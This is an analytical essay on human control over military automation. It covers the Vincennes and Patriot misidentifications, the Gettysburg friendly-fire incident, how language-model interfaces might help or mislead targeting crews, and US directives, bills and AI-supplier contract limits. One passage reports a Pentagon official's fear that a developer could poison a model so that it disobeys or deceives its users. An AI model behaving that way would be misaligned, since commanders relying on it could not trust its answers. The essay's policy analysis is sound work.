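The first serious error was labelling the airliner an F-14. The supervisor had pointed his IFF indicator at the airport when the track appeared, and the indicator did not follow the aircraft automatically. For almost 90 seconds it kept accepting replies from around Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew away. Fogarty concluded that the Mode II code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, helped by atmospheric conditions that carried signals unusually far. So the signal was probably real, but the supervisor attributed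 it to the wrong aircraft. An operator then tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screen the senior officers were watching.

The flight schedule might have corrected this. But the sailor who checked it found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office.

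### How a climb became a descent

Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who kept the ship's picture of air traffic up to date, began reporting over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the first report at 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire.

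Rogers was watching the gunboats on his screen and relied on an experienced air-warfare officer sitting beside him. This officer passed on the reports without looking at his own console, which would have shown the altitude rising. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and thought reliable. The large screens could not show altitude. The officer also had to talk to headquarters by radio about both the air and the surface battle, and Fogarty thought this had made him less able to judge the track himself.

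Fogarty never fully explained the coordinator's reports. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who already expect an event unconsciously fit new information to it. Another possibility was a mix-up between range and altitude. As the aircraft approached, its range fell from 14 miles to 12 and then 10. Someone who heard only those numbers and took them for thousands of feet would have thought it was diving.

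Time pressure cannot explain all of it. More than nine hours after the shooting, the ship's written report still gave the airliner's altitude as 7,800 feet and descending. One supervisor did remember 7,800 feet at six miles, but the tapes show that the airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea. Crowe also described the aircraft as diving in his first public account, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* points out.

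The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that the altitude alone would have settled the question, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked, and this one had not answered repeated warnings. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Rogers had already let the aircraft come well inside the 20 miles at which he had permission to fire, which suggests that he was still open to evidence and that a correct altitude might have changed his mind.

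The warnings were poor. The ship addressed some to an "Iranian F-14" or "Iranian fighter", and an airline pilot who heard one would have had little reason to think it was for him. Fogarty found that the standard wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. According to Cox, the ship made none of the calls on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using.

### Was the captain told about another aircraft?

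A well-known explanation for the false report of a descent is a mix-up over track numbers. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis matched the two tracks and switched to the second number without alerting anyone. The data network then reused 4474 for a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. In Cox's account, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, and someone answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

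The tapes support part of this story and confirm the change of number at 06:48. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester sent out 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east. A minute later, an operator at a fire-control console on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds. The console would have shown an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The airliner never reached that speed, but members of the crew later remembered 445 or 450 knots. Another operator recalled an altitude of 12,000 feet at a time when the airliner was at 8,400.

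The tapes do not show Rogers asking the question or anyone answering it. Fogarty's team could not recover what Rogers and the air-warfare officer did at their consoles, and the account of the question comes from Rogers, who gave it in talks and interviews from 1990. The timing also fits this account poorly, because the reports of a descent reached Rogers shortly before he fired, more than a minute after the five-second look-up. The tactical information coordinator, who made those reports, remembered that the number had changed.

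Fogarty's investigation found that no "track crossover" occurred on the data network, meaning that the network never gave the number 4131 to two aircraft at once. A person could still have typed the old number. The mix-up is therefore a plausible cause of some of the false speeds and altitudes, but Cox states it more firmly than the evidence allows.

### The frigate that judged correctly

USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and followed the same aircraft. Two of its operators identified it as a civilian flight carrying pilgrims. One of them remembered telling the officer who ran the ship's combat centre, but the officer did not remember hearing it. Their captain, Commander David Carlson, decided the aircraft was no threat because it would not pass close to the Sides, it emitted no military radar signals, and he doubted an F-14 could do much harm to a ship. According to a U.S.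 Naval Institute account, the track had also not behaved like a combat aircraft.

Carlson did not pass this on. According to Cox, he assumed that the Vincennes, with its far more advanced radar, had better information than he did. This was reasonable as a judgment of the radar, but it overlooked the people between the radar and the captain. Trust in an automated system can do harm even on a ship without that system, if it leads someone with the right answer to stay quiet.

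No one in the Navy faced discipline. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty had recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested also showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

Even with better displays, the crew would have been under time pressure, some of which the ship's own actions had created. Crowe blamed Iran for starting the gun battle and for letting an airliner fly into it. Cox reports that other commanders at the scene blamed Rogers's aggressiveness and that the Vincennes had chased the gunboats into Iranian waters.

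### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot system uses radar and computers to detect, classify and shoot down missiles and aircraft. Its operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army crew in Kuwait saw the icon for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The object appeared to be coming straight at them. They sent it an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired. The target was a Royal Air Force Tornado coming in to land, and both of its crew died.

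The British board of inquiry traced the misclassification to rules in the Patriot's software (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). The rules were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles that exist worldwide. The Tornado's path met these rules as it began its descent at about 18,000 feet. The board thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

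The Patriot also checked for a friendly IFF reply, but this protection failed for two separate reasons. The Tornado should have answered in Mode 4, an encrypted code, but its equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft over Iraq also used a simpler code called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Patriot's software treated the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy, even though it was partly due to the battery's own set-up.

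A missing IFF reply is weaker evidence of an enemy when more friendly aircraft are flying. Suppose that 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery for each anti-radiation missile fired at it, and that 1% of them have faulty IFF. Eleven tracks will then give no reply, and ten of them will be friendly. If the software's rules match the missile and one in five of the silent aircraft, it will label three tracks as missiles, and two of those will be friendly. If the rules match the missile and only one in a hundred of the silent aircraft, about ten in eleven missile labels will be correct. This invented example illustrates why the board objected to broad rules even though the crew had checked for IFF.

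The crew had about one minute to decide. Their picture of the sky was incomplete because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, though people still decided to fire.

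Their training made them more likely to do so. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had taught them little about recognising a false alarm. The board thought that the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. US Central Command's own investigation found that the crew had followed the rules, had not been negligent and had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

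Talbert describes Patriot crews who saw contrary evidence and trusted their system over it. That description fits this crew poorly, because the evidence they could see mostly agreed with the icon. The contrary evidence was at headquarters, or in the codes they had not loaded.

Less than two weeks later, on 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot took the Patriot for an enemy system and attacked its radar, but nobody was hurt.

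The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy, meaning automation, and that their operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The panel also criticised poor combat identification and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the panel called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

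Fox News reported that the panel still judged the Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the rate of fratricide (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces) unacceptable, at 18% of engagements. The two assessments are compatible, because a system can do its main job well and still endanger other aircraft. The figures also match, since two aircraft and nine missiles make eleven engagements, and two in eleven is 18%.

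Training also contributed to this. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft "have atrophied". The Army later changed the system's hardware, software and tactics.

### Opposite errors, opposite remedies

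More trust in the console would have helped on the Vincennes, where an officer who relied more on it and less on colleagues would have seen that the aircraft was climbing. It would not have made a Patriot crew any slower to fire. General advice to trust or distrust the machine is therefore of little use to a crew that does not know which situation it is in.

In both cases, a misleading identification signal came early, and the first label remained in place despite later evidence. Someone outside the crew had better information, or could have got it, but did not pass it on in time. The people who fired also had reason to believe they might be killed if they waited.

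Human error and machine error were not entirely separate in these incidents. The IFF indicator on the Vincennes made the supervisor's mistake easy because it kept picking up signals from the airport after the aircraft had left. The Patriot's mistake began with people, who had written rules that were too broad and sent a battery to war without its communications equipment.

### USS Gettysburg

The same kind of accident happened in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting, USS Harry S. Truman. Both aviators ejected and survived. Returning American jets had been mistaken for anti-ship missiles, following missile and drone attacks on US ships by Houthi forces in Yemen.

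Navy investigators, in a report released in December 2025, judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. He had a poor grasp of the situation, and his team in the combat information centre did not help him regain a clear picture of it. The investigators also criticised the lack of training with the rest of the carrier group and the lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when they think a superior is making a mistake.

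This incident resembles the Vincennes case more than the Patriot cases, because information that could have stopped the shot existed but did not influence the captain. It also suggests that more modern equipment had not solved the problem, since 36 years after Flight 655 a crew with a later version of Aegis still fired on an aircraft it should have been able to identify.

### What a language interface could have repaired

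None of these failures involved a language model. The claims below about how a language interface might have changed them are inferences that no experiment has tested.

A language interface could have helped the Vincennes crew most early on, before they had settled on identifying Flight 655 as an F-14. The sailor who looked for the flight in a printed schedule had to allow for time zones and delays in a dark room. An interface connected to the schedule could have answered a question such as "Which airliners could be leaving Bandar Abbas now?" with "Iran Air 655 to Dubai was due out 27 minutes ago, and no departure has been recorded." A badly designed interface might have searched only for flights due at that minute and replied that there were none, which would have repeated the sailor's mistake and made it seem more authoritative.

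Software that answers questions about altitude helps only a person who asks. If someone asked whether 4131 was climbing or descending, the software could read the latest values from Aegis and reply, "Climbing, 12,000 feet." The air-warfare officer already had that answer on the console in front of him and did not look, because he had no doubts about what he was hearing.

A warning that appears without anyone asking for it would have been more useful. In the last three minutes the recorded altitude rose by more than 5,000 feet. Software could have detected that someone was calling this a descent and shown Rogers a message: "Crew reports 4131 descending. Radar shows it climbing." An arrow next to the altitude, of the kind Crowe suggested, would have shown the climb more reliably and needs no language model. But an arrow cannot detect that someone has just said the opposite, and a language model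 makes it much easier to compare speech with data.

The software's task would still have been hard in that room. People were shouting, the guns were firing, and a sharp turn had thrown books and loose equipment to the floor. So many people had joined the main voice circuit that it was hard to pass on information. The operator who reported falling altitude on another circuit did not give a track number, so the software would have had to guess which contact he meant. It might also have missed the word "descending" and given no warning, or raised so many false alarms that the crew learned to dismiss them.

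The time available was also very short. If the first report of a descent came 25 seconds before the decision, and the software took five seconds to recognise the contradiction and the captain another five to read the message, he would have had 15 seconds to reconsider while fighting a surface battle. A warning about the IFF code could have come almost four minutes before the decision, because Aegis never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner. But it would have been weaker evidence because, as Crowe pointed out, an attacker could easily reply in Mode III or not reply at all.

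An interface might also have helped by taking over routine work such as drafting the radio reports to headquarters, which would have given the air-warfare officer more time to look at the console. Someone would still have had to check the drafts, since the interface might have copied the F-14 label into each one.

For the Gettysburg, the most plausible benefit is similar. Junior sailors may hesitate to contradict a captain, and an automatic message that a track matched a returning American jet could have given them evidence to cite. Its effect would have depended on whether the ship's systems held that match in a usable form and whether the captain would have paid more attention to a message than to his crew.

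### What it could have made worse

The track-number story shows how a correct answer can mislead. If Rogers had asked an interface, "What is 4474 doing?", it could have replied truthfully, "4474 is descending at 448 knots," which would have sounded like an answer about the aircraft he had in mind. A fuller reply, "4474 is a friendly aircraft 110 miles to the south-east," would have exposed the confusion at once. Better still, the software could have added that the aircraft he had been calling 4474 was now 4131. The designers' decision to include or omit these few words would have determined whether the answer was helpful or dangerous.

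A model that summarised the crew's conversation might have reinforced the wrong label. After the supervisor's announcement, many people repeated or remembered hearing "F-14". Crowe noted that three others had backed the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but they might not have reached it independently. A summary such as "Four operators report a descending F-14" would have made one person's mistake look like four observations. To avoid this, the software would have to separate what sensors measured from what people said, and work out who was repeating whom.

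In the Patriot case, the main danger is that a conversational interface would have made the wrong classification more convincing. If the crew had asked what the track was, an interface that relied on the Patriot's software would have answered, "An anti-radiation missile heading for this battery." If the crew had expressed doubt, it could have accurately cited the flight path and the missing IFF reply as reasons. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers more often after a conversation. This gives some grounds for concern, although the software in those experiments was set up to persuade.

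A better interface would have shown how weak the evidence was: "No reply in Mode 4. Mode 1 codes are not loaded, so a friendly aircraft could not be recognised by that code." The crew might then have waited or called the neighbouring battery. To produce this message, the software would have needed the battery's settings as well as the radar track, and its designers would have had to anticipate the missing codes. If they had, an ordinary warning light when the crew switched on the system would have been better, because the crew could have dealt with the problem hours earlier rather than in the one minute they had to decide.

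No interface at the battery could have repaired the Tornado's transponder or replaced the missing communications equipment, and a chat window would not have narrowed the software's rules. In both 2003 and 1988, much of the remedy was to improve sensors, data links, training and displays. Any faults in these would also have affected a language interface added on top.

An interface that made it easier to fire would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes either. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar beam for the missile, while the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong keys. Letting them speak the command would have fixed a real design problem, but it would also have removed one of the few delays before the crew fired at the wrong target.

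The Navy could test much of this, because the Vincennes tapes recorded the airliner's position, height and IFF code second by second. Crews who do not recognise the case could fight the same battle in a simulator, some with the 1988 displays, some with a simple arrow showing whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, and some with a language interface. In some runs the aircraft should be an attacking F-14, because otherwise an interface that led every crew to hold fire would get a perfect score.

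## What existing rules on human control require

The law of war binds anyone who commands through a language interface, just as it bound the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries. The Pentagon also has a policy on autonomy in weapons, and AI companies set conditions in their contracts. The people who wrote these rules were mostly thinking about weapons, so it is often unclear how far the rules apply to conversational software.

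### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The current version requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This standard is looser than it may sound. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". The 2023 version doesn't either. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's *The NDAA* (2026), explains that people have to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but nobody has to control it by hand. An officer could therefore assess the area, launch the weapon and leave the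 rest to its software. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement varies with the situation.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but all tanks of a given model do not. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets by itself, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack.

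Both kinds must undergo realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and be tested again when their software changes. Their interfaces must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from its operator. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

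A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that, as of 2019, no weapon had ever had to go through the review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one, or the Pentagon had granted waivers. Congress has since required annual reports on approvals and waivers.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the public standard.

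### A chat system, an orchestrator and an agent

The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", so a chat system that only recommends targets probably falls outside it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also conclude that the directive does not extend to decision-support systems. A lawyer could try to argue that targeting software counts as "related equipment", because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel they need to be self-sufficient. But a program such as Maven serves many different weapons, all of which can work without it.

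An orchestrator that sends attack orders to armed drones is much harder to separate from the weapon. Whether the orchestrator needs senior review depends on the kind of order it is built to accept.

| Order the system is built for | Likely category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| "Watch that vessel" (unarmed drones) | Outside the directive | No |
| "Destroy track 4170" | Semi-autonomous | No |
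| "Destroy any tank in the valley" | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| "Shoot down any missile that attacks this base", with an operator who can intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, because of an exemption for defending bases |

A text box accepts both the second order and the third, while a conventional control panel may have a button for the second and no way to express the third. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if its designers do not intend it to act autonomously in any mode. To stay within this exemption, the designers of an orchestrator would be wise to limit the model to a single attack command, which requires a track the operator has already selected.

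Ambiguous words can also make it unclear which category applies. If an officer orders an attack on "the blue truck" and two trucks fit, the software chooses between them, and one could argue that it selected the target. Just Security describes a similar problem in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for each tank separately.

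An agent that prepares a strike for one-click approval is the hardest of the three to classify. If it only fills in a proposal, it resembles the chat system. If the click also lets it send the coordinates to a weapon, it looks more like part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, because a person selected the target by clicking. It would not need senior review in either case. The directive does not set a minimum time for the decision or specify what evidence the person must see. If the Pentagon's assurance that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets is accurate, the system would fall outside the autonomous category, but the testing rules for semi-autonomous weapons might still apply.

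The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI apply more broadly, to all its AI. One calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. Defining and testing uses is much less straightforward for a chatbot that will answer almost any question about a target than for a vision model that labels vehicles. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that some AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

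These principles and the directive are policy, which the Pentagon can change or waive more easily than a law. In January 2026 it created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, including some on testing, as Kane and Chaudhry explain. The strategy that created the board also calls for the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release, which leaves very little time to test them for use in targeting.

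### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whether or not the software behind it counts as a weapon. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out the duties in most detail. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution as binding.

Suppose an officer reads a language model's summary of 40 reports: "Compound 12 houses a rocket unit. Five civilians are likely to be nearby."

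*Distinction* means that forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. Under the Protocol, if there is doubt about whether a place such as a school is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not. A model's summary can hide this doubt. If 38 old reports mention rockets and two recent ones mention children, the summary may mention only the rockets, so the officer has no doubt and no reason to apply the presumption. To meet the duty, the officer needs to know how recent the evidence is and whether any of it suggests civilian use.

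*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A model can estimate the harm, but a person still has to judge whether the advantage justifies it. That person needs the range as well as the single figure. An estimate of five civilians harmed might summarise a range of four to six or a range of zero to forty, and a commander could reasonably approve the strike in the first case and refuse it in the second.

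*Precaution* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. When a compound has been on a target list for weeks, opening the most recent reports on it takes a few minutes, so skipping them would be hard to justify. A crew with one minute to respond to an incoming missile may have time only for the summary. The UN mission's finding on the Minab school was based on this duty to verify.

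Whether a decision was lawful depends on the information reasonably available at the time. An officer who relies in good faith on a summary from a tool with a good record may therefore have acted lawfully even if the summary was wrong. Relying on a tool is harder to defend when nobody has measured how often it makes mistakes.

### Does an interface need its own legal review?

The Protocol also requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break the law in some or all circumstances. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) reports that US forces have carried out such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. These reviews are separate from the senior review, which checks a weapon against Pentagon policy, and from testing, which establishes what the weapon can do.

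Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Adding a language interface to an armed drone's controls changes how people select its targets, so it should count as a modification. The case for reviewing a chat system that only makes recommendations is weaker under current US rules. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to review decision-support systems as a "means or method of warfare". The word "method" gives them some support, since it refers to how forces fight and not just to their weapons. But few people would call a database or a spreadsheet a method of warfare, and a state that accepts the argument would need to decide which software to exempt from review.

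A review might also achieve less than its supporters hope. It assesses whether forces could use the weapon lawfully, and officers could use almost any chat system lawfully if they checked its answers. A system that was wrong 5% of the time would probably pass, even if busy officers rarely checked its answers.

Model updates also complicate legal review. Wood and Hamilton note that forces have good reason to retrain models on fresh battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. Small changes in training can also alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. A legal opinion on the language interface a service bought in January may therefore be of little use in assessing the version it uses in June.

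### The UN talks

States began discussing lethal autonomous weapons in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked on a draft text, and in 2023 the United Nations set the goal of a binding agreement by 2026. According to Just Security, states had not met that goal by July 2026, partly because they disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The experts were due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

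Before the conference, many states wanted a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has argued for banning autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. It also wants to limit the targets of other autonomous weapons and the duration and area of their use. Russia and the United States have opposed a new treaty and rely on existing law. China has supported a ban but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. One of its criteria is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.

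The experts' draft describes its subject as a weapon system that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. A treaty based on that description could cover an orchestrator that accepts the order "destroy any tank in the valley", but it would not cover a chat system that ranks targets for a commander, even if the ranking strongly influences the commander's choice.

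### What Trump and Xi discussed

The US and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. President Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not specify any. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

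In November 2024, the US and Chinese governments both published accounts in which President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but without a text it is unclear what "involved" means. An officer who approves a list of 50 targets with one click could count as involved in all 50 decisions.

### Defence acts and pending bills

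Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to report on its AI and to set its own standards. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 and to explain why. The Pentagon must also develop a standard way to assess its AI models by June 2027 and apply it to its major AI systems by January 2028.

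The assessments may matter more for language interfaces than the waiver notices do, because they also cover software that is not a weapon. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, so Maven easily qualifies. An agent that 40 targeting officers use might not qualify, although its errors could do more harm than those of a popular office tool. Congress also set no minimum level of performance.

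The drafts of the 2027 act go further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force, including software for planning and target development. This is the clearest attempt to bring chat systems under the rules. The Pentagon would decide most of what the guidelines contain, but they would have to identify which people authorise, supervise and end a use of force.

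The Senate version focuses on autonomous weapons and gives more detail. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that it would specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires, including supervision by operators, a way to intervene and records of how the system selected targets. As of July, the Senate version did not directly address the waiver, so Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether the Pentagon would keep that power.

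Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill in June, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". A chat system that does any of these things is covered only if it is also such a weapon, so software that recommends targets from a separate computer could fall outside the bill.

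The bill would make a commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. But it defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That officer could be a general who never sees the target, so the bill would make it clear whom to blame without improving how the target is checked.

Schiff's bill would also bar a drone that loses communications from choosing a new target by itself. The rule would not have saved the family in the earlier example, because an officer had already selected the truck they climbed into.

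Another bill, which Senator Chris Coons drafted for the U.S. Senate (2026), would require personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI. That would be difficult when an enemy jams the link.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also limit how armed forces use their models. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Company officials worried too about what untrained users would do with Claude's output.

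The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, gave a different reason for the dispute, according to Washington Technology. He worried that forces might come to depend on a single tool they could not trust, and that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it disobeyed or deceived its users. That danger exists with any supplier, so it is a better argument for testing every model and buying from several companies than for excluding one.

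A stronger argument for the Pentagon's side is that elected governments and their commanders, unlike private companies, are accountable for how a country fights. A commander also needs to know before a battle that a tool will work. Anthropic's best reply is that a supplier may know its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, and that a seller can normally refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

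President Trump barred the federal government from using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared them a supply-chain risk. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight. In August a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon.

A court victory does not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude, and the June memorandum gives it another way to pressure suppliers. The White House told agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. It also ordered them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, subject to exceptions of up to a year. According to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, many see this rule as a response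 to the fight with Anthropic. The memorandum does not settle whether a model's refusal to recommend a target counts as a company preventing its use.

OpenAI accepted different terms in an agreement it reached in February 2026. The contract language it published afterwards allows use for all lawful purposes, but forbids the Pentagon to let the system independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends largely on the government's own rules, and Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement rather than constant control. OpenAI said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so loosening the directive later would not loosen the contract. In the drone contest, OpenAI's technology was to be limited to translating commands.

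Neither company's limit on autonomous weapons would have prevented a language model in Maven from summarising intelligence about a target. A person still decided whether to strike, so the weapon was not autonomous.

### Rules for weapons, software for decisions

Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to test a program built into an armed drone's control station under realistic conditions, give it an interface that operators can understand and have lawyers review it. The directive probably does not apply to a chat window in a planning system, even if it uses the same language model and an analyst copies its answer into a target list. If either program described a school as a barracks, the mistake would endanger the children there.

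The commander who approves the strike has the same legal duty to verify the target in both cases. The June memorandum calls for all national security AI to be reliable, but it sets no acceptable error rate and, as Kane and Chaudhry point out, names no office to ensure reliability. No public rule specifically requires the planning software to show the commander its sources, its error rate or the reports it left out. The commander is therefore legally responsible for checking a summary, but under the rules on weapons, whether the commander is able to check it depends largely on the software's designers.

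## Which human-control requirements should apply

Every check on a language interface takes time, so a requirement is justified only if it prevents a likely mistake with an acceptable delay. It also has to work in daily use, because a busy officer can start clicking through almost any check out of habit. Freestone proposes some of the strictest requirements, in a list of 16 recommendations for the Australian Army. The Pentagon's drone developers are much more optimistic about plain-language orders.

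### Freestone's line between low and high stakes

The Australian Defence Force grades risks by consequence: insignificant, minor, moderate, major or catastrophic. Freestone treats the first two as low stakes and the rest as high. The Army should encourage low-stakes uses, such as translating, summarising documents and querying internal databases. It should not let agents issue orders, connect directly to command-and-control systems, communicate with other agents or act by themselves in open-ended situations. A person should approve any agent output that leads to action outside the software.

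Freestone would not accept an interface just because it misunderstood orders no more often than people do. Guilt, loss of face and the threat of punishment encourage people to communicate honestly, but a court martial cannot punish an AI agent. This is a good reason to hold a person responsible for every order, though it does not show that an equally accurate machine would do more harm. A better reason to hold the interface to a stricter standard than people is that a fault in one model can affect every unit that uses it.

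Freestone sorts tasks into low and high stakes by type, but the stakes depend on how people use the result, so the distinction is less useful than it looks. A summary of travel rules can do little damage, but a summary of reports on a compound can help put a school on a target list. In Freestone's example of an agent that flags information as important or unimportant, the worst outcome is that staff miss something important. For targeting staff, that could be a report of children at the site. Sending a camera drone to the wrong bridge is usually a minor mistake, yet the recommendations would forbid a language interface from sending the drone.

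For the uses that remain, Freestone suggests structured prompts where practical. The user fills in set fields instead of writing freely, which makes it harder to leave out something like a time limit. But users have to learn the format, which Freestone concedes may not be worth the effort for some applications. Fields also don't prevent vague wording if they accept entries like "the blue truck" as a target.

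Freestone generally prefers a machine back brief, in which the software restates what it is about to do and the user confirms or corrects it. This slows every exchange and cannot guarantee that the software will then do what it described. Users also gradually learn to give more precise orders. The back brief can mislead if the model bases it on the officer's sentence. It might describe a flight to Mill Bridge while the tool call contains the coordinates of a different bridge. Ordinary software should therefore generate the back brief from the tool call and highlight every value that the officer did not supply.

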